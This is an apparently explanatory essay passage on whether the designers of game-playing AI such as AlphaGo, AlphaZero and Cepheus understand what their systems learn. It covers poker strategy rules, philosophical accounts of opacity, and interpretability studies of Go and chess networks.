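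Xu and colleagues measured exploitability in eight benchmark games. In a larger poker game, they instead had the programs play 20,000 matches against five opponents that followed hand-written rules. Their two new methods won an average of 11.6 and 11.3 chips, while two older neural versions of CFR lost 7.8 and 2.0. These matches, like Libratus's, don't measure how much a best-responding opponent could win.

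### Putting strategies into words

Ganzfried and Yusuf wanted strategies that a person could remember. They generated 100,000 versions of the ten-card game, each with different probabilities for the cards, and solved them all. They then used 80,000 of them to build and test decision trees, which predict the size of a bet by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Deeper trees were more accurate, but the number of branches grew exponentially. From a tree only four questions deep, they extracted two rules:

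- With a hand that beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands, check or make an extremely small bet.
- With a hand that beats 95% of them, bet everything, provided that at least 10% of the opponent's possible hands are strong.

The rules are easy to follow, but they differ from the strategy the solver found. In the example with equally likely cards, a player with the 10 bets $3 under the second rule, while the equilibrium bet is $1.80. Neither rule covers bluffing, so someone who followed only these two would go all-in only with excellent hands, and an observant opponent would soon stop calling. Ganzfried and Yusuf knew that betting differently with weak and strong hands is easy to exploit, but they left it to future work to measure how exploitable their rules are.

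Wang and colleagues tried to preserve mixed strategies, in which a player chooses between actions with set probabilities. They trained a decision tree on more than 250 million decisions from the commercial solver to reproduce its probabilities. The tree starts with 156 numbers describing the situation, such as the strength of a draw (a hand that needs another card to become good). Each branching point uses just five of these numbers to divide the probability between branches. Each path through the tree ends in a single action, so a hand gets a mixed strategy when its probability is split among paths that end in different actions.

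To turn this into a rule, they compare the hand with others that the solver plays differently in the same situation. They compare the ten and nine, for example, with a jack and a four, which the solver always folds, and with a queen and a nine or a jack and a seven, which it never folds. The rule describes what separates the groups, including the strength of the draw and how the hand compares with the rest of the range.

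They tested the rules by asking eight configurations of language models to predict the solver's probabilities for a hand whose answer the models hadn't seen. The scores below are the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities for each action. With three actions, a model that always folds a hand the solver always calls scores 0.67. Liar's Dice is a bluffing game with hidden dice.

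| What the model received | Hold'em | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Also the numerical summaries | 0.256 | 0.171 |
| Also the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| Also the rule comparing similar hands | 0.100 | 0.105 |

With the rule, the model picked the solver's most frequent action in 76.1% of hold'em cases, up from 57.2%. The numerical summaries alone made the predictions worse, so more information about the solver's calculations doesn't necessarily help.

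These results show that the rules contain real information about the strategy, but there are reasons to doubt that they explain it. In hold'em, the 156 numbers include the solver's own estimates of what hands and actions will earn. A rule to continue because the hand has a higher expected value doesn't explain why the value is higher. However, the Liar's Dice version leaves out the values of individual actions, and the rules still helped. The method also uses the solver's answer for the hand to choose the comparisons, though it never shows that answer to the model. A player would have to find useful comparisons without that answer. Finally, Wang and colleagues tested language models, not people.

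The readable tree is also a simpler replacement for the solver's strategy. It has only about 700 adjustable numbers, and its average error is 0.087, compared with 0.021 for a neural network with about 500,000. Wang and colleagues also calculated the tree's exploitability in two endgames from the last betting round. A version limited to five numbers per branching point lost about 0.35% of the pot to a best-responding opponent, and a version that could use all the numbers lost about 0.14%. These losses are small enough to make the tree a useful approximation, at least in those endgames, and readers can use them to judge roughly how far to trust it. Ganzfried and Yusuf reported no such measurements for their rules.

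With the ten and nine, GPT-5.5 initially assigned an 88% probability to folding. After receiving the rule, it assigned 59% to calling, 41% to raising and 0% to folding, which is close to the solver's strategy. The rule explains why the hand should not be folded, since it is one of the draws strong enough to continue, but not why the solver raises with it exactly 37% of the time. If hold'em resembles the ten-card game in this respect, the solver could probably have moved some of those raises to a similar hand without becoming noticeably easier to beat.

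## Is understanding the training algorithm the same as understanding what it produces?

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple machine and teaching it much as people teach a child. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, he wrote, people who use a machine for ordinary calculations aim to have a clear picture of its state at every moment. Lovelace had said that a computer does only what people know how to order it to do, which seemed strange to Turing when applied to a machine that learns. He had little evidence for his view, since the one learning machine he had experimented with had learned only a few things.

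Sixty-nine years later, Timothy Lillicrap, who helped build AlphaGo and co-wrote the 2016 paper on it, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording made much the same point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They write that a few screens of code are enough to define and train a network that plays Go well. They understand this code and teach it to students, and after training they can inspect every weight and every calculation. But neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network "chooses one Go move over another".

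This direct testimony from one of AlphaGo's designers contradicts the claim that they understand how their system decides. It dates from 2019, so later research might have provided that understanding, but Lillicrap and Kording also argue that it will be hard to achieve.

### Does a short description have to exist?

Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding something requires a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that good play depends on a few important rules and many lesser ones that together still matter a lot. This would explain why instruction books have never captured the game. Image recognition provides some further evidence. Researchers can shrink networks that recognise everyday objects to about 100,000 adjustable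 numbers, but not easily any further, and people can't understand even these smaller networks.

They also propose that a useful description of a trained network would let programmers write a strong one directly, without training. Deep Blue's makers did roughly this for chess, but nobody could do it for AlphaGo's value network. Failing this demanding test doesn't rule out partial understanding, since a doctor can explain what a heart valve does without being able to build a heart. But if playing Go well really depends on many rarely needed rules, a partial explanation would leave out a lot of them, and the program's mistakes might come from those.

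Part of their argument relies on the enormous number of possible games of Go, which is weak evidence that Go has no short solution. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of a thousand, and whoever takes the last match wins. There are more than 10^260 possible games, yet a player needs only one rule to play perfectly, which is to leave a multiple of four whenever possible. Better evidence is that people have looked for a short solution to Go for so long without finding one.

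Lillicrap and Kording also say that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, which is complicated. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, but they couldn't work this out from any general principle. This describes image recognition well, and it partly describes the 2016 AlphaGo, which learned from human games. But AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own play.

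*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. One standard measure of the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's algorithm are both short, so by this measure the megabytes of weights produced by training contain hardly any more information than the training program itself.

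The program that trained AlphaZero's network is a compact description of that network. But nobody can use this description to explain a move, because getting from the program to the weights takes thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm and the result of running it are distinct for anyone with limited computing power.

Much simpler programs demonstrate this. One kind updates a row of 64 cells, each black or white. At every step, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so a complete rule is a list of eight colours. Researchers applied three such rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54,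 they kept improving slowly as they picked up partial patterns. Rule 30 differs from each of the other two in only two of its eight entries. Anyone can understand all three rules completely in a minute and still not know which of them produces a predictable result.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities, and regularities make a compact description possible. AlphaGo's final value network made almost the same error on new positions as on those it had trained on, so it can't simply have memorised the training positions, and there is probably something general in it to describe.

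People might not be able to use the description. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give an example from logic, where a single connective meaning "not both" can replace "and", "or", "not" and all the others. With only that connective, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". Logicians learned something important from this reduction, but it makes everyday reasoning much harder, so how good a description is depends on what people want to do with it.

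Queloz and Beckmann argue that people simplify what they know partly so that they can demonstrate it and teach it to others. A system trained only to predict well doesn't need to do this, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", meaning that it predicts accurately but is too complex for anyone to follow. AlphaGo Zero's training fits this account because it rewarded accurate predictions. It also penalised large weights, but smaller weights are no easier to read.

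### One system, two algorithms

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a system carries out, knowing how its code does so, and knowing what happened on a particular run. A person can have any of these without the others. In a footnote, Creel adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. AlphaGo's designers know the algorithm that guides the learning, but that doesn't mean they know the one the system learned.

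*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the subject differently. The table below matches both sets of terms to the five kinds of knowledge.

| Term | What it requires | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency (Creel) | Knowing which algorithm the system carries out | Procedure for the training algorithm, mechanism for the learned one |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | Knowing how the code carries out the algorithm | Procedure for the training code, mechanism for the weights |
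| Run transparency (Creel) | Knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data | A run |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Being able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time | A run that a person can follow by hand |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Having an intuitive explanation of every input, weight and calculation | Mechanism |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Being able to prove where training will end up | A guarantee about the training |

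The most important thing Cepheus's designers know about it is a limit on how much its finished strategy can lose, but neither set has a term for such a limit.

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean transparency of the learning algorithm, and holds that modern neural networks lack it. Researchers can prove that training a simple linear model will reach a single best solution, but they don't know why the training methods for neural networks work so well, and can't guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. Duede and Davey (2024) seem to disagree in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They call the training of a neural network transparent and only the trained network opaque, pointing out that beginners often have to program the training method themselves.

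Both can be right, because Duede and Davey are describing the steps of training and Lipton its result. Counterfactual regret minimization is an intermediate case, because its designers can prove that in two-player poker the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, but not which one.

### Do the designers understand the learning?

Stein and Raidl (2026) go further than Lipton in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, arguing that the learning process itself is opaque, even to designers who have all the code, data and settings. They compare it to complex systems in nature, in which small differences grow and every part affects the others.

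One source of difficulty is the choice of starting weights. Programmers draw these at random, and changing a single parameter of the random distribution can decide whether training works at all. Another is feedback. Each step of training changes a weight according to

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

where the slope measures how much the error would change if that weight alone increased slightly. But the slope also depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Finally, the result can be very sensitive to the training data. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers altered a single training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. After training on the altered set, the network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images.

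Designers therefore often can't foresee even roughly what a choice will lead to without trying it. DeepMind found by experiment that AlphaGo's value network memorised human games, and that the weaker policy network worked better in the search. Stein and Raidl discuss only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. This covers the value network, which learned from positions labelled with the result of the game. Self-play adds another loop, because the network helps to produce the games it learns from.

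Knowing the training algorithm seems to be a fairly good guide to whether a program will become strong, but a poor guide to what its weaknesses will be. When Facebook's team rebuilt AlphaZero, they had good reason to expect a strong program, but they could hardly have foreseen how its handling of ladders would change during training.

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because the features that cause it are essential to learning. They may be right about the details of training, but counterfactual regret minimization shows that feedback can make every step hard to predict without ruling out a proof about the overall result. Each player's regrets depend on the other's current strategy, and the probabilities can swing widely from one iteration to the next, but the theorem about the average strategy still holds.

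### The weights and the code leave nothing out

The simplest reply from people who think the designers do understand their programs is that the code and weights together are a complete description, so there is nothing left to know. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, agrees that neural networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, because anyone can inspect every weight and calculate with it. But Duede thinks this isn't enough, since nobody can interpret the resulting formula in terms of the thing it is about. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that they have a complete description, but say they still don't understand the network.

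In 1950, Turing described the mistake behind this reply. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The assumption is often useful, but it is easy to forget that it is false.

AlphaGo's value network has roughly four million weights and applies nearly all of them at each of the 361 points on the board, so evaluating one position takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. Someone who did one every second without stopping would need about 44 years. They would then have a number such as 0.4, but still wouldn't know what about the stones made it 0.4 rather than 0.1.

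A tabular poker strategy like Cepheus's does better, because each entry has a plain meaning. But the table contains no reasons.

In Kuhn poker, a complete strategy for both players consists of only 12 probabilities, which a person could memorise in a few minutes and then play perfectly. If the bet became twice as large as the ante, neither player should bluff, but someone who knew only the 12 numbers would go on bluffing. Someone who knew why the players bluffed could work out the new strategy. Queloz and Beckmann count the ability to answer such "what if" questions among the main signs of understanding. By that standard, a complete description of the strategy isn't enough for understanding, even in a game with three cards.

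The reply is right that complete access makes the network easier to understand. Researchers can change one stone on the board and run the network again, or remove part of the network and see what happens, which they can't do with Lee Sedol. But they still have to study the network to understand how it decides.

### Nobody understands large software either

Engineers also seldom fully understand large programs that people wrote by hand. Creel describes climate models to which programmers have added new parts over many years, along with patches to make the parts work together. Some patches have no scientific rationale and remain only because the model fails without them. Eventually it becomes hard to say what algorithm the whole model follows. In cosmology, researchers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and the comparison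 revealed coding errors that the field hadn't known about. According to Silver, AlphaGo's code was also very intricate, even without counting the networks.

So it would be unfair to expect AlphaGo's designers to know every detail. But the cosmologists could trace the discrepancy to particular pieces of code and correct them, while researchers usually have to retrain a neural network when something goes wrong. Creel's example is a Google network that had learned to recognise dumbbells. When researchers generated images of what it had learned to recognise, the dumbbells had arms attached, probably because most of its training photographs showed someone lifting them. It is hard to tell which artificial neurons to change in such a case, so researchers usually add photographs of dumbbells without arms. DeepMind apparently responded in a similar way to AlphaGo's mistake in the fourth game against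 Lee.

Designers can understand a program even when it runs a very large computation. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Their program checked 1,834 cases and took more than a month, and nobody can check the whole proof by hand. Duede and Davey argue that Appel and Haken still understood exactly what the program was doing. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it had reached and how it was checking it, because it followed the same steps they would have. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned to do the same job and never made a mistake in tests. Its designers could say which case it was judging, but they could not say how it was judging it.

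Engineers could trace Cepheus's entries back to the rules of poker, much as Appel and Haken could follow their program. But nobody chose the entries for a reason, so there is no programmer to ask why one of them is 37%. In Kuhn poker, the whole calculation is small enough to check on paper.

This reply also counts against the argument that AlphaGo is safe because its makers understand it. If nobody really understands large programs, then AlphaGo's makers don't understand AlphaGo either.

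### The designers understood enough for their purpose

A better reply is that understanding always serves some purpose, and DeepMind's purpose was to build a program that wins. The training algorithm is the right thing to understand for that purpose. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who doesn't know how a trained network learned can do little with it beyond the one task it already does. Someone who knows the learning rule and the architecture can improve the system or apply it to something else. AlphaGo's history supports this, since AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both came from changes to the training procedure.

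Duede gives an example from mathematics in which a network's opacity did no harm. Researchers suspected a connection between two kinds of properties of knots, and trained a network to predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then measured which inputs mattered most and used the three that stood out to formulate a conjecture. The mathematical result had to be justified by a proof, so it didn't matter that nobody could explain the network. Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues more generally that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm because it is reliable, without knowing how it works inside.

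If the purpose is to win at Go, this reply is correct. The designers tested the value network on new positions and measured how much it added to the program's strength, and the program won the match. But someone who wants to know whether a program is safe needs to know when it will go wrong. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine departs from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which it works as designed but gets the wrong answer. As far as anyone has reported, AlphaGo's response to Lee's move 78 was an error of conclusion. Understanding the code helps designers prevent errors of functioning, but it did not enable them to predict this error.

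A good track record can't fully substitute for understanding. Duede and Davey borrow the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. The only reason to believe the genius's next result is that the earlier ones were right. AlphaGo's designers were in much the same position when the value network gave a high estimate. The search provided some check on the estimate, but the search relied on the same network.

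The designers of Cepheus were better off, because they could measure its exploitability without knowing why any entry in its table has the value it does. Duede and Davey recommend a similar approach for mathematics, in which people who can't follow how an AI system finds its proofs can pass them to a checking program they do understand. The designers therefore understand Cepheus well enough for someone who only wants to avoid losing money, but not for someone who wants to learn to play like it.

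### Where people understand both

Even in Kuhn poker, where people understand both the training algorithm and the strategies it produces, understanding one doesn't require or guarantee understanding the other. Kuhn worked out the equilibria in 1950 by analysing the game, including what each player could infer about the other's card and what a call would cost. Counterfactual regret minimization didn't appear until 2007. A student can learn why the first player bets the Jack a third as often as the King without knowing the algorithm, and a programmer can write the algorithm correctly, run it, and get the right probabilities without understanding the reason for any of them.

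A programmer who knows the algorithm can tell before running it that the average strategy will approach one of the equilibria that Kuhn found. But the programmer has to run it to learn which one, and as Leal's experiments showed, the answer may be hard to explain even then.

Nobody has an analysis like Kuhn's for Go, so anyone who wants to know what AlphaGo's value network learned has to examine the network itself.

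## What have researchers found inside game-playing networks?

DeepMind hasn't released the networks of AlphaGo or its successors, so most outsiders study similar open-source programs. For Go these include KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which copies AlphaGo Zero almost exactly. Leela Chess Zero, a separate program, applies AlphaZero's method to chess. DeepMind's researchers have examined the inside of AlphaZero itself, but mainly its chess network. The most fully explained network solves a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban.

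### Human ideas in AlphaZero

Four years after AlphaZero appeared, researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain worked with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik to find out whether its network had learned anything that chess players would recognise. They used a method called probing, described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021).

For each position, each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some fact about the position from the activations in one layer. The fact might be whether a player still has both bishops, or how freely the pieces can move. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to extract.

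McGrath and colleagues took concepts such as material, mobility, king safety and threats from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They trained probes to predict these concepts from the network's inner layers, using up to 100,000 positions from human games for each probe. Since a probe might compute a concept directly from the pieces, they also trained probes on the raw board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the board, so the network had evidently done some of the computation.

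Researchers also tried to predict the chess network's estimate of who was winning from human concepts alone. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaGo Zero went through a similar stage in Go, when it captured stones greedily. The chess concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, so the order was probably not an accident.

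This was the first good evidence that AlphaZero's network contains ideas people can name, but McGrath and colleagues call their results "far from a complete understanding". The probes reconstructed many concepts only partly. A probe also can't show that the network uses a concept. The network could compute king safety in one layer and ignore it in every later one, and the probe would be just as accurate. The study also left out AlphaZero's tree search.

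### The vocabulary of Go

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) applied probing to Go in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They wrote that "relatively little is known" about why Go programs play so well. Many Go concepts are too vague to define in code, so they used comments that volunteer teachers had written on about 9,500 games. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on a position.

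They did this for two networks, one that had learned to imitate human moves and ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play. Each score below is the probability that a probe gives a higher rating to a position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Term | Meaning | Imitating network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
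| Pincer | An attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | A row of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | An enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | A move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The low scores are mostly due to the comments, because teachers often don't mention an eye that both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board, the average scores rose to 0.96 and 0.98.

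The two networks' scores for different words were very closely correlated, at 0.97. Human Go terms were about as easy to read off from the network that never saw a human game as from the one trained entirely on human games. This is a little reassurance for anyone who feared that self-play would produce a network with nothing in common with human Go, but Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that either network uses these concepts to choose its moves.

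### Concepts that people didn't have

Probes can find only concepts that researchers can already name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a Google DeepMind project later published in *PNAS*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lacked.

Their method looks for the smallest pattern of activations that goes with a particular plan in AlphaZero's play. Unlike the earlier probing study, it uses the tree search as well as the network. Two filters then remove most of the patterns. A pattern has to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and it has to be teachable. They tested this second requirement by checking whether another AI program that lacked the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task.

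The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four leading grandmasters. In one example, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row, as the first step in moving its pieces to the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in examples of a concept, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it chose.

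Four grandmasters is a small sample, and the test measured whether they agreed with AlphaZero, not whether they understood the reasons for its moves. They learned from examples because there were no words for the concepts. KataGo's developer suspected that professionals had become comfortable with moves like move 37 in much the same way, through practice. Still, this is the best evidence that people can learn at least some of the concepts in these networks that go beyond human theory.

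### Patterns of stones

The nearest equivalent in Go is Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*. They studied KataGo's value network by removing stones from a position and recording how its estimate of White's chances changed. For two stones, A and B, the size of their joint effect is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

where v is the logarithm of White's odds of winning. In an invented example, suppose v is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 1.1 with both. The joint effect is 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.6, so the stones are worth 0.6 more together than their separate effects add up to. The same kind of sum works for larger sets. Zhou and colleagues also measured a second kind of pattern, which counts if any one of its stones is present.

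Each additional stone analysed doubles the number of boards to evaluate, so the researchers analysed only ten stones per position, five of each colour, and left the others in place. Ten stones require 1,024 boards and allow about 2,000 possible patterns. Only 100 to 250 of these patterns had a sizeable effect, and together they closely reproduced the network's estimates.

Even 100 patterns for one position are too many to learn from, so Zhou and colleagues picked out 50 combinations of stones with guidance from professional players and calculated how much each contributed to the estimate. Some results made sense to the professionals. In one position, adding a white stone to a group lowered the group's value, and the professionals agreed that the stone was a wasted move. They couldn't explain others. One set of three stones favoured White by 1.00, which on this scale would raise White's chance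 of winning an even game to 73%. Replacing one of those stones with another produced a set that favoured Black by 1.15.

The network may have learned something in these cases that the professionals don't know, but the results may also be side effects of the method, since a board with half its stones missing is unlike anything in a real game. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the network's estimates levelled off when one colour had many more stones than the other, and they had to correct for it. The study produced a list of patterns in the value network, but the list covers ten stones at a time, and nobody could explain some of the most interesting patterns.

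### Reading a ladder

To show that a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see how the output changes. They usually do this by activation patching, in which they run the network on two nearly identical positions and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, the copied activations contained something that the decision depended on.

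Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, used patching to study how Leela Zero evaluates ladders, the diagonal chases that AlphaGo Zero learned late. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a defending stone, called a ladder breaker, stood in the ladder's path. Without any search, the network gave the attacker's next move a typical probability of 39.7% when the ladder worked and 3.4% when it didn't.

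Leela Zero's network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for every point on the board. Du found that copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers (1,805 numbers in total) produced 79.9% of the effect of adding a breaker. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. The network's answer about the ladder also appears almost as early as possible. Information in this kind of network moves at most two points across the board per layer, so it needs about four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder in Du's example.

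This result explains where the network stores its answer much better than how it computes that answer. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to produce the signal in channel 118, but these alone recovered only 31.5% of the effect. After the first few layers, the calculation spreads through so much of the network that Du gave up on mapping it. These findings apply to ladders running in one of four diagonal directions. The network handles the other three equally well, but with separate mechanisms.

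Du also made a prediction by examining the weights that produce the network's final output. These weights showed that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass, and that it also draws a little from the third row from the bottom. Du therefore expected one of four boards, identical except for rotation, to give a higher probability of passing, and it gave two to three times the probability of the others. A Go player would have expected the same answer for all four boards, because they are the same position. The boards were artificial and the quirk was minor, but studying the weights did help Du predict what the network would do.

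### Looking ahead without a search

Research on Leela Chess Zero has partly solved Eric Jang's puzzle about how a network can substitute for a deep search, at least for chess.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chess program's policy network works out future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the board. They turned off the program's tree search. The network is a transformer, the design used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It is fairly easy to study because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

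They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They kept the ones that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't, which left about 22,500. In a typical puzzle, a player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player's next move wins. (They count each player's turn as one move, so this winning blow is the third.) There were three main findings:

- Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the correct first move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.
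- One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often moves information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers.
- A probe could name the best third move with 92% accuracy.

Together, the three experiments are convincing because the probe shows that the network represents the future move, and the other two show that the network depends on that representation. Jenner and colleagues claim only that this happens in some positions, and they chose positions where it was likely.

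In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh seems close to the limit, since probes could barely detect it. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good lines of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had worked out both.

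But the mechanism varied a lot with the type of puzzle. The attention head from the earlier study mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. The 2024 explanation therefore left many ordinary puzzles unexplained. Seven moves is also far short of the depth that AlphaGo's search reached against Lee Sedol. Any information a network has about much later positions presumably comes from something other than working through the moves.

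### When the network has the answer and plays something else

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that even a complete account of this look-ahead would often not be enough to predict the network's move, including in puzzles where look-ahead finds the solution.

Researchers studied the same chess network with a technique called the logit lens, which takes the activations from an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the final output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped there. The moves get better in later layers. In a tournament between versions of the network stopped at different layers, the rating was 1,082 after the eleventh layer, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the fifteenth and last.

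But in some puzzles, a middle layer has the right move and the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

Researchers repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed. It was still working, but something in the last layers overrode it. The square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, the same attention head still passed information back, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

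The researchers suspected that the network preferred safe play. The solutions to 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. To test this, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added a small amount of that change at the fourteenth layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

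This is good evidence that caution is a main cause, although Sandmann and colleagues say they can't describe precisely how the network implements it. Avoiding risk generally makes sense in ordinary games, but not in most chess puzzles.

The researchers also checked whether the designers had trained the network towards the wrong target. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of its tree search, as AlphaGo Zero's did. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. So the training target was right, but the network still fails to match it. The designers of these programs know the program's goal exactly, but that doesn't tell them which habits the network will pick up during training.

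With enough search, the full program usually recovers the right move, though it needs more simulations than it would without the last layer. That fits AlphaGo's design, in which the search can overrule the policy network. Explaining how the program decides therefore requires explaining the search as well as the network.

### Splitting a whole network into features

Most of these experiments test one idea at a time. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to describe a whole chess network at once. In it, Lin, Jin and colleagues studied BT4, a newer Leela Chess Zero network.

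A single artificial neuron usually responds to a mixture of unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one isn't very informative. Lin and colleagues trained additional modules to reproduce the output of each part of the network from a large dictionary of features. They allowed only a few features to be active at a time, hoping that each would then stand for one thing. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the two kinds of module averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons.

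The researchers then described some of the features with rules that a computer could check. A rule's precision is how often it is true when the feature is active, and its recall is how often the feature is active when the rule is true.

| What the feature seems to stand for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
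| The square where the network's preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The descriptions are excellent for simple facts but much rougher for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to several narrow features sharing one broad idea. That is plausible, but it would mean that "threatens checkmate" is too coarse a description and that the correct one has not been found. The precision of 67% also means that in a third of the cases where the feature activates, it is responding to something else.

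Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. Lin and colleagues weakened features one at a time to see which affected each move. They found features that represent the bishop supporting the queen and an enemy rook that seems to defend. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that put too much weight on defensive duties connected with one of White's pawns. This seems to fit the earlier finding about caution, although the network is different.

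DeepMind couldn't give this kind of explanation for move 37. It identifies which things on the board affected the choice and how, based on experiments inside the network. But it took a large research effort and a good deal of human interpretation to produce, and it explains only one decision. Lin and colleagues write that the understanding of Leela's internal computation "is still incomplete".

### Sokoban, the nearest thing to a full account

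In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Researchers studying the game have concentrated on a type of network that DeepMind introduced in 2019. The network receives a picture of the level, chooses a step, and keeps a memory between steps. It has no built-in search algorithm or simulator to plan with.

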